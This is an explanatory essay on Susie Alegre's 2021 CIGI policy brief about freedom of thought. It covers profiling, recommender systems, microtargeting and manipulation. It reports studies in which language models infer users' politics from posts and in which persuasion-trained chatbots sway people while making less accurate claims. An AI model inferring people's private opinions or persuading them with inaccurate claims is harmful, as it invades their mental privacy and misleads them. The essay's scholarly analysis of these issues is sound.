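# Susie Alegre's "Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age"

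## The brief and the right it relies on

*Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age* is a policy brief by Susie Alegre, an international human rights lawyer. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, published it in May 2021 as Policy Brief No. 165. It concerns the right to think freely, which most people take for granted and lawyers have rarely invoked in court. Alegre argues that companies now build technology to get inside people's minds and influence them. She says this engages a right that no public interest can override, and that states therefore have a legal duty to regulate the companies.

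Alegre sums up her case in four points. First, digital technology and artificial intelligence increasingly affect how people think, feel and behave, so regulators need a new perspective that starts from freedom of thought and opinion. Second, technology affects all three elements of the right: to keep one's thoughts and opinions private, not to have them manipulated, and not to be penalised for them. Third, states must not violate the right and must protect it from businesses by creating adequate legal and regulatory frameworks. Fourth, technologists and lawmakers need to think carefully about the future they want and create incentives that drive innovation in a new direction. The duty to regulate is the most important legal claim, and it follows only if freedom of thought is absolute and what companies do counts as interfering with it.

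### From Cambridge Analytica to the brief

Alegre studied French and philosophy, then took a master's degree and a doctorate in human rights law. She practises from Doughty Street Chambers in the United Kingdom. Much of her earlier work dealt with counter-terrorism, extradition and anti-corruption, and had little to do with computers. She was also a deputy High Court judge by the time The Freethinker (2024) interviewed her.

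In *Inside Your Head* (2021), Alegre recalled reading in January 2017 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that offered "behavioural microtargeting", meaning messages tailored to each voter's inferred personality. She thought more than privacy was at stake, but when she looked for cases and scholarship on freedom of thought in the digital age, she found almost nothing. In Response-ability.tech's *An interview with Susie Alegre*, she said that her own Facebook feed, where everybody agreed with her, had perhaps made her complacent. She would never know whether anyone had deliberately influenced her thinking, but the possibility disturbed her.

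Most of the brief's argument, including the three elements of freedom of thought and the duty to protect people from the private sector, was already in Alegre's 2017 article *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, published in the European Human Rights Law Review. Alegre conceded that observers doubted whether microtargeting worked, but argued that aiming to change people's votes without their noticing was itself an attempt to interfere with freedom of thought. She said lawyers should not wait for the technique to succeed before asking whether it was lawful.

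A grant from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation in Europe, then paid for research into how the right might be used in court in the UK, Ireland and Spain. Alegre described that research in a March 2020 blog post, *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, which has the same title as the later brief. By then she was worried about lending, hiring and criminal justice as well as elections. In early 2021 she published a longer article for EU lawmakers in a European law journal, and the brief's introduction repeats two sentences from its abstract almost word for word.

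### An absolute right, and who owes it

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, made much of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights legally binding on the states that joined it. Article 18 covers freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and Article 19(1) covers the right to hold opinions without interference. Both articles protect the inner space of the mind, which lawyers call the *forum internum*. Speaking, publishing and worshipping fall outside it, and the state may limit them.

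The UN Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the Covenant, gave the authoritative interpretation of Article 18 in *General comment No. 22* (1993). It wrote that Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought. States cannot suspend the right even in a public emergency, and no one may compel a person to reveal their thoughts. States may restrict only the outward practice of a religion or belief, and only to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. National security is not a permitted ground. In *General comment No. 34* (2011), the committee likewise allowed "no exception or restriction" to the right to hold opinions.

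Privacy and freedom of expression are qualified rights, while freedom of thought is absolute. Suppose a government agency scans people's messages for signs that they are inclined to commit fraud, and one of them sues. If she relies on privacy, the judge asks whether a law authorises the scanning, whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary and proportionate to that aim, and whether it discriminates. The agency can admit that it intruded and still win, because preventing fraud is a good reason and the intrusion may be modest. If she relies on freedom of thought, the judge asks only whether the agency interfered with it. Her claim fails if it did not, but if it did, she wins whatever the statute says and however much fraud the scanning prevents.

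Because the right is absolute, the difficult questions are all about what counts as "interference". Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers change people's minds every day, and no court will hold that they all violate human rights. In CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024), Alegre and Aaron Shull, the think tank's managing director, acknowledge that not every influence on a person's thinking breaches the right, and that courts still lack a legal test for telling which ones do. In the 2017 article, Alegre had already suggested that the right's strength on paper had led people to ignore threats to it in practice. That strength could also hurt her side in court, because a judge who cannot consider whether an interference was justified has a motive to define interference narrowly.

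Her argument needs one more piece of law, because the Covenant binds states and not technology companies. The UN Human Rights Committee reads it as requiring states both to refrain from violating rights and to act to secure them. *General Comment No. 31* adds that a state may itself breach the Covenant if it fails to take appropriate measures against harm that private persons or companies cause. This supports Alegre's third key point fairly well, but the duty extends only to rights that are "amenable to application between private persons or entities", and courts have hardly considered how far freedom of thought fits that description.

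In Canada, the legislature has not acted on such a duty. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, points out in *Technology-Facilitated Mind Hacking* (2024) that most interference with inner freedom comes from private actors, while the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms directly binds only government. She concludes that these freedoms are arguably "empty" in Canada.

Some lawyers want the positive duty to go further. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, the first report by a UN Special Rapporteur devoted to the right, recorded claims that states must also create an "enabling environment" for free thinking. Ahmed Shaheed, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, found it uncertain what this would entail and passed on a warning that governments could use such a duty to justify propaganda and re-education campaigns. That is a serious objection to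 a state taking charge of how its citizens think, but it has less force against Alegre. She wrote in her longer 2021 article that the point was to prohibit certain practices, whoever uses them, and not to direct thoughts towards whatever the state considers best.

### Where the three elements come from

Neither Article 18 nor Article 19 lists the three elements. Alegre took them from a 2006 commentary by the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the European counterpart of Article 18, and cites the page in her 2017 article. Support for them in the UN's own documents is uneven.

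The ban on compelled disclosure in General Comment 22 supports the right to keep thoughts private. The right not to be penalised for them has strong support in General Comment 34, under which no one may lose any Covenant right over opinions that are "actual, perceived or supposed", so a wrong guess about someone's views is no defence. The right not to be manipulated has the weakest support. Article 18(2) forbids coercion, but the committee's examples are threats of force and penal sanctions, and Shaheed notes that the Covenant's drafters did not want "coercion" to cover moral or intellectual persuasion. The treaty does not define the line between persuasion and manipulation.

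In 2017 Alegre listed a right "not to reveal" one's thoughts, which she explained as protection from being coerced into revealing them. The brief describes a right to keep thoughts and opinions private. This wording is broader, because software can infer a person's mood from her data without making her reveal anything.

Alegre writes of "thoughts and opinions" together throughout the key points, although the Covenant puts them in separate articles. According to Shaheed, the Covenant's drafters said only that the two words were not identical but were close in meaning and complementary. One commentary he quotes treats thought as a process and opinion as its result, while some courts regard opinion as a kind of thought. The distinction makes little difference to Alegre's argument, because both rights are absolute.

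The scope of the right also depends on what counts as a thought. International law doesn't define the term, and the experts whom Shaheed consulted disagreed about it. The legal scholar Nita Farahany limits it to mental products with rich content, which excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. Others regard emotion as part of thinking. On Farahany's reading, software that detects boredom or sadness might never interfere with freedom of thought. Alegre takes a broad view. Her 2017 article included political opinions, feelings about Monday mornings and the choice of what colour socks to wear. It also cited a 1997 decision in which the European Commission of Human Rights accepted that a parent's choice of a child's name fell within the concept of thought.

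It is just as unclear how far the right extends. Several contributors to Shaheed's report, including Alegre, argued that a diary or search history may be part of a person's thinking, not merely an expression of it. Shaheed was wary because absolute protection for such records would cause difficulties in the justice system, where investigators routinely ask for them.

### Why not leave it to privacy law?

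In the brief's introduction, Alegre observes that digital regulators have so far concentrated on privacy, data protection and freedom of expression. She thinks these rights matter, but in a later CIGI brief, *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (2022), she calls them "gateway rights" that protect thought only indirectly, by guarding the ways into the mind.

One weakness of a gateway is that the state can open it for a good enough reason. Another is that data protection law regulates the use of data, while the harm Alegre has in mind is an effect on a person. In the longer article of 2021, she predicted that developers would learn to get the same results without the information that the law controls, through "personalisation without the personal data". She gave no example, and it remains a forecast, but the argument does not depend on it. Kate Jones, an associate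 fellow at the policy institute Chatham House, wrote in *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020) that a company can capture people's attention without intruding on their privacy, and that a campaign can manipulate political thinking without personally targeted messages. For example, a feed that never ends holds the attention of a user about whom the company knows nothing, and privacy law does little to address this.

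The older rights may be enough, at least where personal data is involved. Shaheed notes that the right to privacy already gives diaries and search histories qualified protection, whether or not they belong to the *forum internum*, and that states already have positive duties under other rights which could do a good deal for freedom of thought. Judges seem to prefer the older rights. The Human Rights Committee has twice found a violation of freedom of expression and then considered it unnecessary to examine freedom of thought. Alegre partly concedes the point in her advice to litigators. In *Inside Your Head*, she suggested that, because the arguments are novel, it may be better to use freedom of thought to support a privacy or data protection claim than to rely on it alone. This is a sensible tactic, but it also means that years could pass without any court deciding what freedom of thought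 covers.

Alegre also has opponents who think existing rights are too weak. In 2014 the legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a human right to "mental self-determination", and campaigners such as the NeuroRights Foundation have since argued for "neurorights", new rights to protect the brain and its activity from technology that can read or alter it. Alegre rejected the idea of a new right in 2017, arguing that the treaties already protect freedom of thought in the strongest terms. She argued that a new right with built-in limits would weaken this protection, because accepting those limits would mean accepting some interference with the mind. In 2022 she still held that there is "no need for new rights" and that what matters is what a technology is designed to do, whether it works through a brain implant or a news feed.

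Alegre has a point about dilution, because states negotiating a new right today would very probably insist on exceptions, and the existing right has none. But nobody has said with authority what the existing right forbids. Alegre acknowledges this gap, and the advocates of new rights are responding to it. Filling it would mean making much the same decisions about what to forbid as drafting a new right would. Alegre wants the Human Rights Committee to make them in a new general comment on Article 18.

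## Profiling and the rights to keep thoughts private and unpunished

Any new general comment would have to deal with profiling, the automated use of data about a person to infer her traits, moods, opinions or likely behaviour. Profiling engages two of Alegre's three elements, the right to keep thoughts private and the right not to be punished for them, because a company that works out what someone thinks may then treat her worse for it. In her articles and interviews, Alegre explains how this might happen.

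### From a "like" to a decision

Suppose a woman who has never mentioned politics uses a social network to follow a country singer, a church choir and a brand of pickup truck. The network records each "like" and, as Alegre pointed out in 2017, can also record what she looked at without liking and how long she lingered. Its software has learned from users who declared their politics which likes tend to go with which party, and it estimates an 80 per cent chance that she is conservative. The network stores this estimate as a label. An environmental charity then pays to advertise a job only to progressives, so she never sees the advertisement and has no way of knowing that she missed it.

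According to Alegre, the insurer Admiral planned in 2016 to set young drivers' premiums by analysing their Facebook posts and likes. Drivers who wrote short sentences, made lists and arranged to meet friends at a set time would count as conscientious. Those who used a lot of exclamation marks, or words like "always" and "never", might count as overconfident. Facebook blocked the plan under its privacy policy. Admiral had promoted the plan as a way to get cheaper insurance, but Alegre expected some drivers to pay more because of their personalities.

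Software can also profile people's moods as they happen. In a 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, Alegre described programs that judge job applicants by their tone of voice and body language, and a company that let staff into a meeting room only if they were smiling. She also mentioned headsets that could light up to tell a teacher that a child wasn't concentrating. (EU law now bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.)

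Alegre's case against such profiling can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Inferences from data can reveal what a person thinks.
2. The person did not choose to reveal it.
3. The law absolutely forbids revealing a person's thoughts against her will, or penalising her for them.
4. So the law forbids this kind of profiling.

The argument depends on the meaning of "reveal". The ban on compelled disclosure does not support it, because the social network did not compel anyone to do anything. Alegre must instead rely on the brief's broader right to keep thoughts private, which no court has confirmed is absolute.

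### Is a guess a way into someone's mind?

It has become easy to guess people's politics from their online posts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on posts from Debate.org and Reddit. The 3,511 Debate.org members had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. The researchers labelled the roughly 2,000 Reddit users by their standing in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The models guessed each writer's party and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

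GPT-4o scored 0.606 when given a user's non-political comments from a single Reddit forum, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The score rose to 0.799 when the researchers used each user's comments from many forums and took the majority of the model's most confident guesses. This was close to the 0.829 it reached with political comments. Older methods needed training on large sets of labelled users, but GPT-4o needed only a prompt. It dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. However, the Reddit sample probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it consists of committed partisans whom other partisans had upvoted. On Debate.org, the equivalent score for non-political posts was only 0.685.

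Even a good score is mostly information about other people. The 80 per cent in the example means that about eight in ten users with similar likes turned out to be conservative. The score contains nothing about the woman's reasons or doubts. A neighbour who noticed her truck might make the same guess without reading her mind. But if she wanted to keep her politics to herself, she has lost some privacy in either case. Intrusion on private thought seems best treated as a matter of degree. A party label captures little of what she thinks, while software that drew on years of her private conversations could infer much more.

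Alegre's most disputed example is a 2017 study of faces. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used 35,326 photographs from dating sites. A neural network turned each face into a set of numbers, and a simpler statistical model used them to predict whether the person was gay. ZME Science reported that everyone in the sample was white, and that the test was to pick the gay person from photographs of one gay and one straight person. The software was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91 and 83 per cent of the time. Human judges were right 61 and 54 per cent of the time.

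The Economist pointed out at the time, in *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality*, that picking the gay man from a pair is much easier than finding gay men in a crowd. Suppose that 50 men in every 1,000 are gay, and that software classifies 91 per cent of both gay and straight men correctly. It would flag about 46 gay men and 86 straight men as gay, so nearly two-thirds of the men it flagged would be straight.

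The study caused an outcry. Two American gay rights groups called it "junk science", and KQED reported that the American Psychological Association, whose journal had accepted the paper, put it through an extra ethics review. The critique *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* reports that Kosinski called the criticism "knee-jerk" and predicted that AI would soon read people's intelligence, politics and criminal inclinations from their faces. A reanalysis that Privacy International summarised was more damaging. It found that answers to a handful of yes/no questions about how people present themselves predicted their orientation almost as well as the software did. Kosinski and Wang reply that two other teams have replicated their result. The replications are good evidence that the pattern exists, but they don't settle whether the software detected anything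 that people weren't already choosing to show on a dating site.

Newer AI models mostly refuse to make such guesses. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked image models from Google and OpenAI whether the person in a photograph was gay or straight, and both consistently declined. Yet Google's model almost always edited a face to "look gay" or "look straight" when asked, and OpenAI's usually did. A separate classifier then told the two sets of altered pictures apart 83 to 88 per cent of the time. All the original faces were computer-generated, so there was no real person's orientation to detect. Stereotypes alone can therefore produce accuracy in the range that made the 2017 study famous.

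In her longer 2021 article, Alegre argued that the study, whether or not it was valid, showed the need for rules to stop AI from inferring things about people's inner lives. Her argument is reasonable as a precaution, but it doesn't establish that software can already infer these things accurately.

### What did the person choose to reveal?

Alegre accepts that people may reveal their thoughts if they want to, but she objects that companies take much more than people agree to. In 2017 she wrote that someone may be happy to let others see that she liked a post about Salvador Dalí and another about kittens, but not to let a company mine those likes for deep psychological traits. Alegre doubted that users give informed consent when they click to accept the terms, because the terms are long and obscure and companies keep finding new uses for the data. She wanted people to have a real choice about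 whether algorithms interpret their activity. Her argument would no longer apply to people who had that choice and opted in.

Recent AI research supports her doubts about consent. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that the personal details people give chatbots can combine to reveal things those people don't expect. Photographs raise the same problem. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that handle both images and text, using 36 kinds of private attribute, and concluded that the main risk came from the models' reasoning and not from perception alone. A person who checks each picture before posting it can't easily tell what the whole collection reveals.

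A harder problem for Alegre is that a "like" is also a form of expression, which the state may limit. In the longer 2021 article, she suggested that the line between thought and expression might depend on whether a person decides to share. Private notes such as a diary would then count as thought, even though they exist outside the head, while a public "like" would count as expression. She cited a UN expert's report that treated an artist's unfinished, unshared work as protected opinion.

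A search is harder to classify, because the user types it into a company's system but isn't trying to tell anyone anything. Simon McCarthy-Jones, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, treats searching as close to thinking. In The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is under threat*, he noted that after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013, Americans made about 10 per cent fewer searches for terms that might get them into trouble, such as "nuclear". He concluded that the suspicion of being watched had harmed their freedom of thought. The figure measures only what people looked up, but people who are afraid to look something up will probably think less freely about it.

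The woman in the worked example expressed her taste in music and trucks but not her politics, so Alegre can fairly say that the network used her tastes to infer her politics. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) explain in *The Right to Mental Privacy* that Bublitz would also reserve absolute protection mainly for thoughts that a person has not voluntarily manifested. But they also note that the European Court of Human Rights has applied only qualified rights when states made witnesses disclose their memories, or made people disclose their religion on a tax form. Unlike the woman, those people knew what they were disclosing. Still, a court that gives qualified protection against forced disclosure seems unlikely to give absolute protection against a guess based on public clicks.

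### Penalties for thoughts, right or wrong

If the network wrongly labels the woman a conservative, her real opinions remain as private as before, but penalising her for the label could still violate her right not to be punished for her thoughts. In the Carnegie Council interview, Alegre compared profiling to a witch hunt. Once the witchfinder had drawn his conclusion from a black cat and a wart, it made no difference whether the accused had ever had "a witchy thought". General Comment 34 supports Alegre's point because it covers supposed opinions as well as actual ones. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, likewise lists freedom from punishment for thoughts "real or inferred" among the attributes that Shaheed identified. Datta and colleagues note that 66 countries criminalise same-sex activity.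 In those countries, a false result from face-reading software could be as dangerous as a correct one.

What counts as a penalty is less clear. Prison obviously does, but the Covenant gives nobody a right to see a particular job advertisement. The woman might do better to rely on its separate protection against discrimination, which covers political opinion. Admiral's plan raises a further doubt, because overconfidence is a trait and not an opinion, and insurers have always charged risky drivers more.

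Alegre tried to address this kind of problem when she discussed software that predicts reoffending. In the longer 2021 article, she distinguished analysing a person's past behaviour from inferring their inner state, and argued that a court would probably breach the right if it treated the person differently because of the inferred state. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because software infers the inner state from past behaviour.

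The same article discusses SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch system that used data available to the state to identify the people most likely to commit benefit fraud. Several NGOs challenged it, and in 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it breached the right to private life. People could not find out whether the system had profiled them or marked them as a risk, and the government did not disclose the algorithm or the data. Alegre argued that personality and inclinations, which the right to private life covers, may also fall under freedom of thought.

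That seems a stretch for SyRI, which estimated what people might do without needing to infer their thoughts. The case mainly shows that a qualified right can defeat a profiling system. It also shows why Alegre wants stronger protection, since a government that loses because its system is too secretive can try again with a more open one.

### When should protection be absolute?

If every inference about every mental state breached an absolute right, courts could not require witnesses to say what they remember. In *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?* (2025), the Dutch legal scholar Sjors Ligthart would avoid this by reading "thought" narrowly. Ligthart relies on the European Court's statement that Article 9 covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". This excludes the choice of socks, which Alegre had included. Political thoughts remain protected,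 because the court has described an intention to vote for a particular party as a thought within the *forum internum*. Bublitz would define "thought" broadly and ask instead how serious the interference was.

Ligthart and van de Pol (2025), in *Freedom of thought: Absolute protection of mental privacy and mental integrity?*, suggest how a court might judge seriousness. Their model is the absolute ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which the European Court applies only above a minimum level of severity. They propose three factors:

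- the mental effects of the interference and the method used
- the vulnerability of the victim
- the context

Serious cases would receive absolute protection under freedom of thought, while the qualified right to privacy would cover the rest. ODIHR explains that the test also includes how much a person has at stake in keeping a particular kind of thought secret, whether she keeps control of her thinking, and whether the other party has power over her, as an employer does.

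Ligthart and van de Pol had brain-reading in criminal justice in mind, but their factors also apply to the woman with the pickup truck. The content favours stronger protection, because political opinion is among the things people have most reason to keep secret. The method is less intrusive than a brain scan, since she chose what to like, although she could not control what the network concluded from it. Her thinking is unaffected. She is an ordinary adult who has lost the chance to apply for one job. On balance, qualified protection under privacy law seems sufficient. If the network passed the same label to a government that jails its opponents, or to prison staff deciding on her parole, the case for absolute protection would be much stronger.

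Ligthart and colleagues leave the purpose of the interference out of their test because weighing it would turn an absolute right into a qualified one. Alegre wants the law to rule out certain practices wherever they occur, but even with purpose excluded, the same software could be lawful in an advertising department and absolutely forbidden in a prison.

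## Recommender systems, persuasive design and the right not to be manipulated

A company that runs a social network can guess a user's politics without changing how she thinks. But it also chooses what she sees each day, decides when to interrupt her and sells advertisers access to her. In Alegre's view, these activities can engage the second element of freedom of thought, the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated.

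### Three ways to act on a user

Suppose the woman with the pickup truck opens her feed. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, gathers the posts it could show her. It predicts how likely she is to like or comment on each one, multiplies each probability by a weight set by the company, and adds the results. Say a like is worth one point and a comment ten. A friend's holiday photo, which she has a 20 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on, scores 0.3. An angry post about immigration, with chances of 5 and 8 per cent, scores 0.85 and goes above it. If she replies, the software will raise its estimate of how likely she is to reply to similar posts and show her more of them, even if nobody at the company wants her to be angry.

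Alegre and Shull argue that selling attention to advertisers encourages platforms to favour emotionally charged posts, whatever the consequences. Teenagers may be especially exposed. Mavinkurve and Lévesque (2024), in *New Technologies Challenge Freedom of Thought*, cite a campaign group's finding that TikTok served some teenage accounts material about body image and mental health every 39 seconds. They also describe the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British Instagram user who died in 2017. A coroner concluded that the internet had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This finding of harm doesn't settle whether anyone manipulated her thoughts.

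Persuasive design means interface features built to change what users do. An endless feed removes the natural stopping point, and a well-timed notification brings the user back. In *Freedom of thought is threatened by states, big tech and even ourselves*, McCarthy-Jones (2024) gives the example of a shopping website that falsely announces that "Abby in London" has just bought a pillow. The shopper may panic that stock is running low, or feel that everyone else is buying one.

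Behavioural microtargeting tailors messages to a profile of the recipient. A campaign against crime might send an anxious voter a picture of a burglar and a sociable one a picture of a street party. Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, built profiles from it and used them to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. Mavinkurve and Lévesque write that the scandal revealed how effective social media is for manipulating voters. It did reveal an attempt to manipulate them, but Mavinkurve and Lévesque cite no measurement of how many votes changed.

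Alegre's case doesn't depend on that number, because she objects to the technique's purpose. She wrote in her 2017 article that any technology designed to manipulate how people think or feel would arguably be impermissible, whatever its ultimate goal. She applied this to governments as well as companies. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, often called the "Nudge Unit", uses behavioural science to steer people towards choices that officials consider better for them or for society. Alegre accepted that its aims were good but said it would need to design its interventions carefully.

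### A Spanish judgment and an old ban

A dispute over voter data in Spain brought some of these worries before judges. A law of December 2018 allowed political parties to collect personal data about people's political opinions as part of their "electoral activities" if they offered "adequate safeguards". Its sponsors said they wanted to prevent another Cambridge Analytica, but the national ombudsman thought the law could lead to one and challenged it in March 2019. He argued that parties could combine data from many sources to infer a voter's ideology, and that modern behavioural analysis could divert voters' will without their noticing. The Constitutional Court had held in 1999 that a campaign message could do this only in very extreme cases, but the ombudsman said that technology had changed the context.

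The court declared the provision unconstitutional on 22 May 2019, as Jove Villares (2021) records in *La inconstitucional habilitación a los partidos políticos para recabar datos*. The judges found in the Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019* (2019) that Parliament had not said which public interest justified the collection. Parliament had also set almost no limits, since parties can carry on electoral activities outside a campaign, and had not written the safeguards into the law. The judges added that they didn't need grounds to suspect that the data would harm anyone.

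In her longer 2021 article, Alegre presented the judgment as recognizing that data protection matters for the absolute right to be free from manipulation. The judgment partly supports this reading. The Tribunal Constitucional held that data protection also serves "ideological freedom", the Spanish constitution's counterpart to freedom of thought, which includes the right to keep one's politics to oneself. But it decided the case under the right to data protection, which it said was not absolute, and it struck down the law for being vague. A precise law with proper safeguards might have survived. The ombudsman also did not challenge the next paragraph of the same article of the law, which let parties use personal data from websites and other public sources during elections.

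Alegre's comparison with subliminal advertising gives her a better precedent for acting early. Such advertisements flash words or images too briefly for viewers to notice. In the same 2021 article, she pointed out that many countries and the European Union banned them from television as soon as they became possible, whether or not they worked. At the time, she saw very little effort to prohibit subliminal techniques online, although the EU has since banned some manipulative uses of AI.

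The comparison shows that lawmakers can reasonably ban a method because of how it is supposed to work. It doesn't show that subliminal advertising violated anyone's human rights, because parliaments may ban many things that no treaty forbids. The two techniques also differ, because a television viewer can't see a subliminal message, while the woman can see every post in her feed but not why the angry one came first.

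### Where does persuasion end?

The most useful official attempt to describe manipulation is the Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019). In it, ministers from the organisation's member states called for public debate on where to draw the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. They suggested that an influence may be manipulative if it:

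- is subliminal, so that people don't notice it
- exploits a person's weaknesses or cognitive biases
- makes a person's decisions less independent or less truly her own

Persuasion, by contrast, would be influence that a person can notice, weigh up and reject. The declaration isn't binding, and its wording leaves room for other forms of manipulation. It appeals to Alegre mainly because it focuses on how an influence works and doesn't require proof that anyone changed their mind.

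A political leaflet should count as persuasion if it names the party that printed it and the reader can throw it away. Yet a leaflet that says "nine out of ten of your neighbours are voting for us" appeals to a cognitive bias, the tendency to follow a crowd, as does much ordinary campaigning. If the definition of manipulation is to exclude such leaflets, "exploits" must mean something stronger than "appeals to".

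The engagement-ranked feed is harder to classify. It isn't subliminal in the usual sense. If the woman has a weakness for angry posts, the software will learn to serve it, just as it will learn to serve her love of country music. Her decisions remain fairly independent if she can easily switch to a chronological feed, and less so if she can't. Shaheed, in his UN report, suggested asking whether users know when and why a platform shows or removes content, and whether they can readily change or appeal the result. On those criteria, only some engagement-ranked feeds would be manipulative. A feed that kept sending self-harm videos to a depressed teenager would be much harder to defend than one that sent her football.

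Suppose a gambling app infers from a man's late-night scrolling that he is feeling low, and so offers him a free bet at that moment. He sees the offer but doesn't know why it came then. The app has exploited a vulnerability at a time when he is least able to decide for himself. On any sensible reading of the declaration, this is manipulation, even if he ignores the offer.

But the technique alone doesn't make it so. The man might ask a mental health app to watch for the same signs and suggest he call a friend. The inference and timing would be identical, but he would have chosen them. Alegre and Shull accept that free and informed consent may sometimes mean there is no interference. They add that consent isn't real if someone gives it under pressure or sells it for a high price, because nobody can sell an absolute right.

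### What experiments have found

In a study published in 2014, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in the feeds of nearly 700,000 people for a week to see whether this would affect their moods. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive ones. The differences were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand. Many users were angry that Facebook had tried to alter their moods without properly asking them, and the company said it should have done the experiment differently. Alegre argued that if the experiment interfered with freedom of thought, Facebook shouldn't have done it at all.

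*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X with 1,256 volunteers before the 2024 US election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down the feed. After only ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

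*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, which randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. This suggests that the shift was more than a passing mood. The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended the shift, or that users adopted their new opinions without thinking about them.

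The evidence for personalised messages is weaker. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many factual claims and tended to be less accurate.

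This casts doubt on the usual story about Cambridge Analytica, in which persuasion is powerful because it draws on secret knowledge of a voter's personality. It also raises a problem for the definition of manipulation. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy is more like the leaflet than the gambling app, yet it may change far more minds, so how strongly a technique influences people is a poor guide to whether it manipulates them. If the chatbot's facts are false, the objection is that it misleads people, and the declaration doesn't mention deception separately.

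### Can a failed attempt violate the right?

In *Foreign Interference Online*, part of CIGI's series on freedom of thought, the security scholar Wesley Wark (2024) argues that disinformation from foreign states has only a limited effect on freedom of thought in a functioning democracy. His working hypothesis is that it rarely changes how a society thinks, although it adds "noise" that makes it harder to think freely and can reinforce existing beliefs. During Canada's 2021 election, according to leaked intelligence, Chinese diplomats and their local helpers received instructions to portray the Conservative Party as too hostile to China. Wark notes that nobody knows whether they followed the instructions or changed any voter's mind. Independent reviews found that foreign interference had not affected the outcome of that election or the one before it.

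Wark's main remedy is public education, and he admits that even official attempts to correct false stories could intrude on freedom of thought. His doubts concern foreign states, which often understand their audience badly, so we can't infer much from those doubts about a platform that records its users' every click. But they raise the question of whether an attempt to influence people can violate freedom of thought if it changes nobody's thinking.

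In her 2022 brief, Alegre answered that attempts to get inside people's minds "do not need to be successful to violate the right". This is firmer than her 2017 position, when she called microtargeting an attempt to interfere and said lawyers should examine whether it was unlawful. On her 2022 view, the Chinese instructions might have led to a violation even if every voter had ignored the resulting messages.

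There are practical reasons to agree with her. People who have been manipulated often don't know it, and a voter can hardly prove what she would have thought otherwise. A law that required such proof would protect almost nobody. Alegre and Shull also suggest that the threat of mind-reading may be as potent as mind-reading itself. This is plausible for surveillance, since sensitive searches dropped after Edward Snowden's revelations. It is less plausible for hidden manipulation, because a person can't be intimidated by a technique she doesn't know about.

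It is also odd to say that someone has interfered with a person's thoughts when her thoughts are what they would have been anyway. If states must protect people from manipulation, they can ban techniques that are likely to manipulate before anyone is harmed, much as they ban drunk driving without waiting for a crash. The risk would justify the ban, so Alegre doesn't need to claim that each failed advertisement violates an absolute right.

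### Empty or too powerful?

McCarthy-Jones supports a stronger right to freedom of thought but worries that, without a clear definition, people who try to use it may find it "hollow". McCarthy-Jones also worries that, because the right is absolute, it could override other important interests. For example, activists might try to silence their opponents by claiming that their speech manipulates people.

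O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, including McCarthy-Jones, explain the legal problem in *The right to freedom of thought* (2023). If one person's right to be free from impermissible influence conflicts with another's right to speak, the first should in principle always win because it is absolute. Suppose that animal rights campaigners show shoppers footage from a slaughterhouse, and a meat company complains that the footage uses disgust to bypass reason. If a court agreed that this was manipulation, the campaigners could not defend themselves by pointing to the value of public debate. Fear of such rulings could discourage people from speaking, which would also damage free thought, because people develop their ideas by hearing those of others.

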